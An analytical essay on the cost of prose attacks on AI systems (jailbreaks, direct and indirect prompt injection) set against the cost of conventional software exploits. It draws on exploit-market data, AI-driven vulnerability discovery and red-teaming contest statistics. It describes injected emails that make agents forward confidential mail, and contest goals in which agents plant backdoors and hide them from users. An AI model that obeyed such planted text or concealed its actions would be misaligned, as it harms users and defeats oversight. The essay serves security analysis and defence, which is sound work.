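# What it costs to attack AI systems in plain language, and what it costs to defend them

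## What counts as an attack written in prose, and how is its cost measured?

A prose attack relies on natural-language text to attack an AI system. The attacker either types the text into the system or leaves it in a web page, email or file that the system will read. Attacks on ordinary software usually need an exploit, which is code or input that turns a flaw in a program into access or control. Writing an exploit takes programming knowledge, while anyone who can write can try a prose attack. People therefore often describe AI systems as cheap to attack and expensive to defend, but whether they are right depends on which costs are counted.

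### One stream of text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its only input is a sequence of tokens, and it replies by adding tokens to the end.

A product built on a language model feeds it several kinds of text: instructions the product's builder wrote in advance (the system prompt), the user's request, and sometimes a document the user wants summarised. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the application joins these texts end to end and the model cannot tell which part came from which source. Conventional secure software separates code from data by design. Builders of AI products mark the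 joins with delimiters, role labels and written warnings, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), these create no hard security boundary. The model's internal design doesn't provide one either, because the same layers process trusted and untrusted tokens alike (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, 2026). Training can teach a model to rank the builder's instructions above a stranger's, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

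An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments, with little supervision. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the application carries out the action that the model's output calls for, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats. Every page an agent opens during a task therefore adds text to the model's input, and a stranger may have written that text. Chatbots have the same weakness, but an agent's errors can lead to actions rather than just text.

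### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. For example, a user might get a model trained never to swear to write a limerick full of swear words. The user needs only what NIST calls query access, the ability to send the model messages. The user gets the output they wanted, so any harm falls on others, usually the developer, who is embarrassed, or third parties if the forbidden material is dangerous. A universal jailbreak works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain, so it is much more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single request.

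A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. In the series of posts *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term, attributes the attack to combining trusted and untrusted text. The name comes from SQL injection, in which a database runs a user's input as code. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's own user. In Willison's harmless example, a user asks a translation app for something other than a translation and gets a poem about pirates. The attacker again needs only query access, and the operator loses control of the product.

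In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the model reads during a task. Willison describes a case with no attacker. A developer had given a chatbot the documentation for one of Willison's programs and asked it for the meaning of life. The chatbot answered as a witty gerbil because its search had retrieved a sample conversation in which someone asks a model to play one. An attacker can use the same mechanism deliberately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests, where one of the emails contains invisible instructions to forward confidential mail to an outside address.

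| Attack | Who attacks | Who bears the harm | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer or third parties | Sending messages to the model |
| Direct prompt injection | The user of an application | The application's operator | Sending messages to the application |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | The user, or the organisation whose data the agent handles | Control over something the model will read |

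People often use these terms more loosely than they are defined in the table. NIST groups jailbreaks and direct prompt injections together as direct prompting attacks, and an attacker can deliver a jailbreak through an injection. The distinctions still matter for cost. A user who attacks from a chat window sees the answer at once and can try again. An outsider who plants text on a web page may never learn whether any agent read it, but needs no account with the product, and one planted text can reach every agent that visits the page.

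### The older argument that attack is easier

Security engineers were debating the balance between attack and defence long before language models. A familiar maxim is that a defender must cover every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. Ross Anderson illustrated this with numbers in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Suppose a large product such as Windows 2000 has 1 million bugs, each of which takes an average of 1 billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who wants to break into an army computer, can spare 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop Paddy, has 10 million hours of testing.

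With a million bugs each surfacing once in a billion hours, testers find about one bug per 1,000 hours. Paddy therefore finds one in a year and Brian finds 10,000. But 10,000 is only 1% of the bugs, so the chance that Brian has found Paddy's is about 1%. Brian has done ten thousand times the work, and Paddy still almost certainly holds a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix exists because the maker does not yet know of it. (The 2001 paper prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which do not follow from its own assumptions. Anderson's later textbook chapter, *System Evaluation and Assurance*, retells the story with 10,000 and 1%.)

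The result depends on there being so many bugs that different testers find different ones. Anderson considered ways the defence might avoid it. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, but the attackers' effort is still far smaller than the defence's. More promisingly, one fix might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler might if half of them came from the same kind of programming error. Or the engineers might make the critical part of the system small enough to find everything wrong with it. *System Evaluation and Assurance* extends the idea of a single fix. If 90% of the vulnerabilities share a cause and one measure stops them all, they count as one vulnerability in the model. The chapter adds that, in practice, the industry spent many years partly fixing that one. So it matters whether prose attacks exploit many separate bugs or are many wordings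 that exploit the same bug, and, if there is only one bug, whether anybody has the fix.

A blog essay, *The worst truism in information security*, rejects the maxim outright. It argues that a defender need not be perfect, and wins once finding and exploiting a weakness undetected costs more than the assets are worth. Sandboxing a program doesn't remove its flaws, but it may force the attacker to find another flaw to escape. Monitoring even reverses the maxim, because a single mistake can expose an attacker who has to stay unseen. The essay is right about what to measure, and it disagrees with Anderson less than it seems to. Paddy's 1,000 hours are also a cost to the attacker. If the secrets on the army's computer are worth more than that, Paddy attacks, and Brian's enormous effort has barely raised the cost of attacking.

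### Three asymmetries under one name

Writers on AI security use "asymmetry" for at least three gaps. The first is how much a person must know before a first attempt has a real chance of working. The second is how much each further attack costs once the attacker has a method that works. The third is the gap between what the defender spends to block an attack and what the attacker then spends to find a new one.

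The skill an attack needs, the effort of repeating it and the effort of repairing the flaw can easily vary independently. A specialist may need months to write a software exploit but can then run it against thousands of machines with almost no further effort, until people install a patch that stops it. In that case, repair can favour the defender. A telephone swindler needs no technical skill but has to spend an hour on every victim. Anderson remarks that software often has high fixed costs and low marginal ones, since the first copy may cost millions and later copies very little. A text that anyone can copy and paste also has low marginal costs, however much work the first version took.

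Anderson's example is mainly about repair, specifically how much searching a defender must do to get ahead of an attacker who has found a single bug. It doesn't cover what Paddy's second break-in would cost. Because Anderson assumes that Paddy knows how to look for bugs, the example is not evidence that beginners can attack.

### The attacker's cost per success

Cost per success is all that an attacker spends, failures included, divided by the number of successful attacks. It has two parts:

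cost per success = F/S + c/p

F is the cost of developing the attack, and S is the number of successes it later yields. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, so an attacker who makes N attempts spends F + cN and can expect pN successes. Dividing the total cost by the expected number of successes gives the formula for cost per success, F/S + c/p, with S = pN. The cost of failed drafts belongs in F, and p is the chance of success once the attack is in use. Besides computing time, c should include the risk of losing an account if the provider closes those it catches.

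F includes skill as hours and wages, though money is a poor measure of a task that only a few people can do. Repeated attempts cost c/p per success. Repairs mostly lower S, because they shorten the time in which an attack can recover its development cost. Transfer, the success of an attack found on one model against another, raises S. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to a specific defence, costs more to develop but has a higher p. Most estimates of these quantities come from red-teaming (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and from bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

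The usual estimate of p is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but its meaning depends on what counts as an attempt. A rate of 1% may mean that one try in a hundred works, or that an attacker who gets a hundred tries at each target succeeds against one target in a hundred. The second result indicates a far stronger defence. In tests of its browser agent published with the Claude Opus 4.5 model, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per test environment, and still called a 1% success rate a meaningful risk. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 63% when p is 1% and k is 100. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a text that has failed once will probably fail again and a good attacker learns from failures, so it is better to measure success within k attempts than to calculate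 it from p. The rate also depends on what counts as success. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes between whether an injection is present in the input and whether it controls the response, and a detector that finds an injection does not show whether it controlled the response.

Willison argues that a fix that works 99% of the time is a failing grade in security, because a malicious attacker will find the remaining 1%. By the formula, this is true when attempts are cheap and one success is worth a lot. But if each attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $20, an attacker with a p of 1% loses money, because each success costs $100 on average.

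The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker spends $2,000 developing a prompt injection. Each attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 2% of the time, and the attacker makes 5,000 attempts before the defender fixes the vulnerability. The attacker gets 100 successes, each costing $20 in development and $5 in attempts, or $25 in total. The table shows what happens if the defender does better.

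| Case (invented numbers) | F | S | F/S | c/p | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, 5,000 attempts | $2,000 | 100 | $20 | $5 | $25 |
| Safeguard cuts p to 0.2%, 5,000 attempts | $2,000 | 10 | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| No safeguard, defender closes the hole after 500 attempts | $2,000 | 10 | $200 | $5 | $205 |
| Attacker rewords the closed attack for $50, 500 attempts | $50 | 10 | $5 | $5 | $10 |

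Fixing a vulnerability quickly raises the cost of each successful attack nearly as much as making each attempt ten times less likely to work, but only if the attacker has to start over. If the attacker can restore the attack with $50 of rewording, each success costs less than it did before the fix.

### The defender's cost

The defender's bill has a different shape. A safeguard is a protection added around a model, such as a classifier that screens inputs or blocks actions, and it runs whether or not anyone is attacking. Over a year the defender pays

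W + R(o + ah) + L

where W is fixed work (building, testing, repairing), R is the number of runs, o is the overhead on each run, a is the share of runs that the safeguard stops by mistake, h is the cost of one such false alarm, and L is the loss from attacks that still get through.

Suppose the safeguard in the table costs $50,000 to build and the product handles a million runs a year. Screening adds one cent to each run, and one run in a thousand sets off a false alarm that costs $5. The safeguard then costs $65,000 in its first year, before any losses from attacks. Suppose also that each successful attack costs the defender $400 and earns the attacker $100. Without the safeguard, 100 successful attacks would cost the defender $40,000. With it, the attacker would have to spend $250 to earn $100, and so gives up. The defender has won by the test in *The worst truism in information security*,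 but is $25,000 worse off than if the attacks had gone ahead. The safeguard would break even only if each of the 100 attacks did $650 of damage.

Real defence costs can be more lopsided than this. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) looked at Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. It made its operators about $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost about $1 billion worldwide, so Rustock's share of that cost was roughly a hundred times what its operators made. Anderson concluded that the money would be better spent on arresting the gangs, since a few of them ran many of the scams. That remedy depends on there being few attackers, which is harder to count on when attacks take little skill to begin.

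## What does it cost to exploit a flaw in conventional software?

Writing an exploit for well-defended software is specialist work, and most of the cost is the specialists' time. They spend much of that time on leads that fail. Most suspected flaws never become usable attacks, so a figure for "the cost of a bug" means little unless readers know how close the bug was to a usable attack.

### From a crash to a working attack

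*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed record of this work before AI. It uses data RAND had obtained on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a group of developers, code-named BUSBY, built between 2002 and 2016. The data did not include how long the developers searched for each flaw, so Ablon and Bogart also asked six teams, companies and individuals in the trade.

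Researchers look for flaws by reading the code or by running a fuzzer, a program that feeds the software malformed input until something breaks. The search usually ends when they find a way to crash the software. A fuzzer takes a while to set up but may then find a flaw in seconds. Fuzzers mostly find shallow flaws, though, and in a mature product other people have usually found those already. Reading code by hand finds deeper flaws but takes days, weeks or months. One company said its searches took about a month on average.

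At this point the researcher has only a suspected flaw. To confirm it, they trace the crash to the code responsible and find a way to cause it every time. Researchers who report flaws to the software's maker often stop here, because the maker needs only a demonstration. An attacker still has to turn the flaw into a working attack, and many flaws can't be used that way. The people Ablon and Bogart interviewed gave very different estimates of the share of crashes that are useful for an attack: 0.5% to 1%, 15% to 20%, 25% to 30%, and, from one researcher with an unusually selective method, as much as half.

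Turning a confirmed flaw into a working exploit took BUSBY's developers a median of 22 days. They finished almost a third within a week, while a tenth took more than 90 days. Specialists are faster because they can reuse pieces of their earlier exploits on the same platform. Books and courses on writing exploits have been easy to find since about 2010, but Ablon and Bogart compare them to recipes, which many more people can follow than can make a new dish from unfamiliar ingredients.

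The last stage is building a reliable exploit chain. A modern browser runs web pages inside a sandbox, which keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer, so an attacker may need a second flaw to escape it. The chain also has to work on busy machines with different software versions. Two of BUSBY's exploits took two years or more because of reliability problems.

### The labour bill

Ablon and Bogart estimated that the labour for one exploit costs roughly $30,000. They took a salary of $150,000, added 40% for the employer's other costs and divided by 261 working days, which gives about $805 a day. They then multiplied this by about 37 working days, the equivalent of 30 calendar days of searching and 22 of development.

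The estimate is meant as a minimum. It leaves out equipment, searches that find nothing and flaws that prove too hard to exploit. If half of all searches failed, the search cost per exploit would double and the total would be about $47,000. The estimate also adds the average search time to the median development time, and the median gives little weight to the few exploits that took far longer than the rest. Judging by the study's histogram, the mean development time was probably 40 days or more. Using the mean would raise the total to about $40,000, though it includes some days when work on an unfinished exploit had been set aside.

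Sale prices suggest a rough upper limit on what an exploit costs to make. Most exploits on the "grey" market, where governments buy, sold for $50,000 to $100,000. A firm that lives off these sales has to spend less than that per sale on average, including what it spends on failed attempts. An ordinary zero-day exploit around 2016 therefore probably cost between $30,000 and $100,000 to make.

Nearly all of that is F, the development cost in the formula for cost per success, and BUSBY's exploits gave their owners a long time to recover it. They lasted an average of 6.9 years before an outsider found and disclosed the flaw, although a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months. The owners of this stockpile had reason to keep it secret, whereas an attacker who uses an exploit widely gives defenders more chances to notice it.

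### Why prices run into millions

When Ablon and Bogart wrote, even a full exploit chain for the iPhone rarely sold for $1 million. By September 2019 the broker Zerodium was offering up to $2 million for one, and up to $2.5 million for an Android chain that needed no click from the victim (Paganini, 2019). In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker based in Dubai, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, up to $5 million for Android, $3.5 million for Safari and $3 million for Chrome. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) uses these offers as a benchmark. In 2026 the top offers were still $7 million for iPhones and $5 million for Android, according to the news site ForkLog.

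Exploits for phones are among the most expensive. In 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian broker with government clients, advertised up to $20 million for them. It offered up to $150,000 for Microsoft Word exploits and up to $200,000 for exploits of either of two makes of firewall (Paganini, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*).

These prices can be far above what the exploits cost to make. Pesoli and colleagues write that price also depends on how useful the exploit is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, the legal risk, and whether there is a cheaper way to do the same thing. The FBI reportedly spent about $1 million on a technique to unlock an iPhone, and the urgency of the case probably affected that price more than the hours of work did. Published figures are also unreliable, since people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart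 that developers and brokers often exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them.

Still, part of the rise reflects harder work. Industry participants attribute it to exploits becoming more complex and taking longer to develop now that the big vendors have hardened their products. RAND's $30,000 figure is an average across many kinds of software from 2002 to 2016, so it would be a poor guide to the cost of an iPhone exploit chain in 2024 even without AI.

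### Stolen passwords and old flaws

Most intruders pay none of this, because they have cheaper ways in. Pesoli and colleagues compare two sets of incident records. In Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, 20% of cases began with an exploited flaw, 22% with the abuse of credentials such as passwords, and 16% with phishing. Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins, attributes 33% of the cases where it could identify the way in to exploits, 16% to stolen credentials, and 14% to email phishing.

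Even an intruder who exploits a flaw seldom needs a new one. The security firm VulnCheck identified 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. For about 71% of them, that evidence dated from after the day the flaw became public. If a target has not installed the patch, the attacker can use someone else's published exploit, and F falls to almost nothing.

Incident records undercount zero-days because the people who use the best ones choose their targets carefully and try not to leave evidence. Zero-days can therefore be valuable even though they rarely appear in the records. But for an ordinary criminal, the alternative to a plain-language attack is usually a stolen password or an old flaw, and seldom an exploit chain worth millions. A plain-language attack that costs less than a zero-day may still be a worse deal than a stolen password or an old flaw.

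### What an AI-found flaw costs

In 2026 Anthropic and others published results from running language models over large bodies of code to look for flaws. Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of such a campaign into five parts: generating candidate reports, checking them, assessing what harm the flaws could do, preparing fixes, and getting those fixes reviewed and released. The cost per confirmed vulnerability is

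(generation + checking) / (candidates × share confirmed)

and the cost per exploitable vulnerability is

(generation + checking + assessing harm) / (candidates × share confirmed × share of those exploitable)

The model describes a defender's campaign. An attacker can skip the fixes and the review, and so pays less for the same flaw.

Anthropic spent under $20,000 on 1,000 runs of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which found a bug in the operating system OpenBSD and produced several dozen other findings. As Pesoli and colleagues point out, the much-repeated "$20,000 bug" figure is therefore not the price of one bug. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833. In the earlier formula, each attempt cost up to $20 and had roughly a 2% to 5% chance of success. The run that found the OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would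 find it.

These were only reported findings. A campaign on the Firefox browser gives a better idea of how many reports describe real vulnerabilities. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's maker. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, so it had about five reports to read for every vulnerability. Some of the other 90 may have described real bugs that don't affect security.

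Anthropic did not disclose what the Firefox search cost, so Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000 for the model and its tools, plus half an hour to two hours of checking per report at $100 to $250 an hour.

| Cost per accepted Firefox vulnerability (assumed inputs) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tools | $227 | $909 |
| Checking all 112 reports | $255 | $2,545 |
| Total | about $480 | about $3,450 |

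On these assumptions, checking candidate flaws can easily cost more than finding them. The total excludes engineering the software that steers the model, and the substantial further work needed for an attack. The share of candidates that prove exploitable affects an attacker's costs more than almost any other factor. If checking a candidate costs $100 and half of them are exploitable, each exploitable flaw costs $200. If only 0.5% are, it costs $20,000. The exploit developers gave RAND those two shares as the extremes for crashes, years before AI did the searching.

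Anthropic also spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to write exploits. Two worked, which makes the cost $2,000 per working exploit. Both were crude and ran in a test environment from which the testers had removed security features. Neither escaped a sandbox, and Firefox's other defences would have stopped both. BUSBY's exploits were fully functional, so the costs are not directly comparable. Their median of 22 days comes to about $12,700 of labour at the study's rates, and Anthropic's cost per exploit was more than 80% lower.

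### Later in 2026

Models have since become cheaper. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and its successor Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 and $40 for the November version. A campaign that used $20,000 of tokens at Preview prices would cost $6,400 at the November prices if it used the same number of tokens. The saving could be larger or smaller, because a newer model may need fewer runs or use more tokens in each.

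The models' abilities have changed more. In September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests behind the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them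 in an exploit chain. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a chain that escaped the sandbox, which the $4,000 experiment had not achieved, and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a prepared file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported comparable work in October, describing five attack chains built with an unreleased internal model. Two let an attacker take over Chrome or attack Safari after a single click by the victim, and one ran code on Linux machines without any click. The others bypassed the Android lock screen and remotely disabled Windows machines. In 2024, Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million for Chrome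 exploits and up to $3.5 million for Safari exploits. Anthropic's chains might not be reliable or stealthy enough for a broker, but they are far closer to what brokers buy than the two crude Firefox exploits were.

Among Anthropic's released models, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests the company reported, including ExploitBench and a set of Firefox flaws. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, is even better at finding vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

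An outsider can't simply buy these abilities at the token price. OpenAI measured Astra's results using special access restricted to approved users, and organisations have to apply to Anthropic for Mythos. Anthropic offers everyone else Fable, which is the same underlying model as Mythos with strong safeguards against misuse. An attacker using Fable has to get past those safeguards, for instance with a jailbreak, so the cost of a software exploit now depends partly on the cost of attacking an AI system in plain language.

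### The baseline for comparison

| Stage | Before AI assistance | With AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | Seconds to months of searching | At most $417 to $833 per reported finding |
| Confirmed vulnerability | About a month of a specialist's time, or $17,000 | About $480 to $3,450, on assumed costs |
| Working exploit | About $30,000 in labour, more with failures | $2,000 for a crude one with defences removed |
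| Reliable chain against a hardened target | Broker offers of up to several million dollars | Built by GPT-6 Astra and by an internal Anthropic model |

A reasonable baseline for an ordinary zero-day exploit before AI is $30,000 to $100,000 and about seven weeks of a specialist's time. A figure for late 2026 is harder to give, because the dollar amounts come from weaker models and OpenAI put no price on Astra's chains when it announced them. The brokers' offers were as high in 2026 as in 2024, but they don't settle the matter, because ForkLog's figures predate Astra's release and an offer shows what a buyer would pay rather than what a seller spent. The evidence supports a large fall in the cost of finding flaws. Anyone with unrestricted access to the best models can probably also produce working exploits for much less than $30,000, and with much less expertise than BUSBY's developers had.

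## How much skill and effort do prose attacks take in competitions?

Before AI assistance, an ordinary zero-day exploit took a specialist about seven weeks of work. The nearest thing to such a figure for prose attacks comes from public red-teaming competitions, where people try to break AI systems for prize money. The organisers log every attempt, including failures, so the logs give some idea of the effort behind each success.

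### The contests

The first large competition was HackAPrompt, in 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes how entrants attacked ten small applications, such as a translation bot, to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries competed for prizes worth $37,500. They solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, although the organisers had thought the applications robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis. On the practice page, about one prompt in 13 worked. These numbers are out of date, because the targets were GPT-3, an early ChatGPT and an open model called FlanT5-XXL.

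Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, came closer to a real indirect prompt injection. Entrants played outsiders who could only send an email to a simulated user. The email had to reach the user's AI assistant, get past a defence and make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. Entrants knew which defence they faced but could not read the assistant's replies. In this first round, 621 people in 224 teams made 370,724 attempts for a prize pool of $10,000, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). The organisers' paper, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), reports that about 3,000 of the attempts succeeded completely. A second round, with better defences and $6,000 in prizes, brought the totals to 839 people and 461,640 attempts.

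Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the much larger Agent Red Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor and judge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and rules for the agent to follow. In one, the agent is a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the entrant tries to get somebody else's records. Entrants could attack by chatting with the agent or by planting text in material it would read. There were 22 models, and the organisers hid their names. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The prizes totalled $171,800.

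Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena followed in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its 41 scenarios, in which agents use ordinary tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action, such as putting a backdoor into a program, and then gave no hint of it in its reply to the user. A program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. Over three weeks, 464 people took part. After Gray Swan removed duplicates, 271,588 attempts on 13 models remained, of which 8,648 had succeeded.

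The Arena has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model by the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Security companies also hold contests. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) describes one from March 2025 that offered $10,000 to people who could talk a chatbot into revealing secret phrases, and received nearly 330,000 prompts. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced a $100,000 game in August, open to "anyone who can type". The detailed counts in the table are older, and the developers have since replaced most of the models involved.

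| Contest | Entrants | Prizes | Attempts | Successes | Attempts per success | Prize money per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, practice page | over 2,800 | $37,500 | 560,161 | 43,295 | 13 | $0.87 |
| LLMail-Inject, first round | 621 | $10,000 | 370,724 | about 3,000 | about 124 | about $3.30 |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | almost 2,000 | $171,800 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 29 | $2.77 |
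| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 | $40,000 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 31 | $4.63 |

In the Arena, an attempt is one try against one model. Entrants saw what the agent did before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, about a quarter of their attempts, and one in eight submissions passed. Each success therefore took an average of 31 attempts, or 8 counting only submitted attacks.

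### Why a success costs more than $5

Nobody could hire people to produce successful attacks for $3 to $5 each. That figure is the prize pool, which the organisers fix before the contest starts, divided by the number of successful attacks. If twice as many people had entered the Arena and done equally well, the figure would have halved without any attack becoming easier.

Most entrants were also unpaid. Gray Swan (2025) paid 161 people in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, and the top ten took about $53,700, or 31% of the money. In both Gray Swan contests, the prizes averaged about $86 per entrant, which is below the company's usual minimum payout. Under the general policy in Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, winnings have to exceed $100, and smaller sums roll over to later contests. People had other reasons to enter, such as enjoyment and reputation, and the top ten won fast-tracked job interviews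 at Gray Swan and the UK institute. Entrants did not pay for the computing.

Paid work gives a better idea of the cost. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence that shows untrusted text to the model as an image, researchers hired seven expert red-teamers through a specialist company. The experts worked a total of 144 hours and cost about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model, with or without the defence. On average, each successful attack cost about $52 and took about 22 minutes of work.

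These experts submitted an attack every three minutes. If an attempt in the Arena took as long, 31 attempts would take just over an hour and a half and cost about $220 at the same hourly rate. That estimate is probably too high, since an entrant who finds a text that works can paste it into another model's window in seconds. But $50 to $220 is a far more believable labour cost per success than $3 to $5.

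It is still less than a hundredth of the $30,000 that a software exploit cost in labour. But the comparison makes prose attacks look like better value than they are, because RAND's exploits were reliable and lasted for years, while many of the Arena's successful attacks failed when Gray Swan ran them again on the same model. A success in a contest also means only that a simulated agent did something harmful once, in a scenario somebody else had set up.

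### From 12 attempts to 200

The averages also hide large differences between models.

| Model | Contest | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arena | about 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | 15 |
| Kimi K2 | Arena | about 21 |
| GPT-4o | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Arena | about 100 |
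| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arena | about 200 |

Rows from different contests are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and the rules for success differed. Within the Arena, attackers needed about 17 times as many attempts per success against the most robust model as against the least robust. Dziemian and colleagues find that robustness depends more on who trained a model than on how capable it is. The gap is unlikely to come from better attackers choosing certain targets, since entrants did not know which model they were attacking and most models drew 130 to 160 different attackers.

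Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, in the 37 scenarios that counted (four more belonged to a pilot). That is about 324 attempts per scenario, but they succeeded in only 13 of the 37. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario. The effort needed to break Opus 4.5 depended heavily on what the attacker had to make the agent do, so the average of 200 attempts per success does not predict how many a particular scenario would take. For the 24 scenarios in which nobody succeeded, the number of attempts needed is unknown.

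Entrants showed no sign of running out of attacks. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. If entrants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, the success rate would have fallen.

The kind of agent made a smaller difference. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents with ordinary tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a computer, and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, resembled the models' safety training more closely. If so, the other two rates may be higher partly because their scenarios were more artificial.

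The route of attack mattered more. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, indirect prompt injections, which plant text for the agent to read, succeeded 27.1% of the time, nearly five times as often as attacks made by talking to the agent directly (5.7%). Only the ratio between these two rates is informative, because they use a different basis from the overall rate of 3.4%.

### Who succeeds

None of these contests directly tested how much skill an attack takes by giving a random group of beginners a fixed number of tries. Entrants chose to take part, and many were probably already interested in the subject. The information organisers published about the winners gives mixed evidence on how much skill they needed.

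Professional experience made very little difference by the end among the four leading teams in LLMail-Inject, which all solved 35 or 36 levels. The winner worked alone and built prompts up step by step. The second and fourth teams came from the security company Trend Micro. The second team credited its early lead to experience building prompt injection detectors, and the fourth-placed entrant worked on training language models. Tran Huu Bach, who came third and also worked alone, treated the challenge as a puzzle and told Microsoft that it suited beginners because it did not take much knowledge or reading.

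Successes are very unevenly spread among entrants. In the Arena, the top 50 users, 11% of entrants, accounted for about 88% each of attempts, submissions and successes. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, the top ten, about one entrant in 200, had 8,955 unique breaks, or 14% of all successes. Five people tied for first place with 924 breaks each, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The challenge had 22 models and 44 scenarios, which make 968 combinations. If a unique break means one combination, each of the five broke at least 95% of those available, and they may well have tied because none were left.

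The top 50 entrants in the Arena accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. If largely the same people led on both counts, their attempts were no more likely to work than anyone else's. The top 50 averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the other 414 entrants averaged about 79 attempts and 2.5 successes. On these figures, persistence set the leaders apart. Their success rate may understate their skill, though, because someone who has already broken the easy models has only the hard ones left.

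Skill shows more clearly in who invents a method. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of successful attacks that had nearly identical wording within each group and worked in at least three scenarios. In each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios, a single person had written all the attacks. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, with only small changes between attacks. For several models, successes rose sharply partway through the contest, probably because someone had found a good template and was reusing it.

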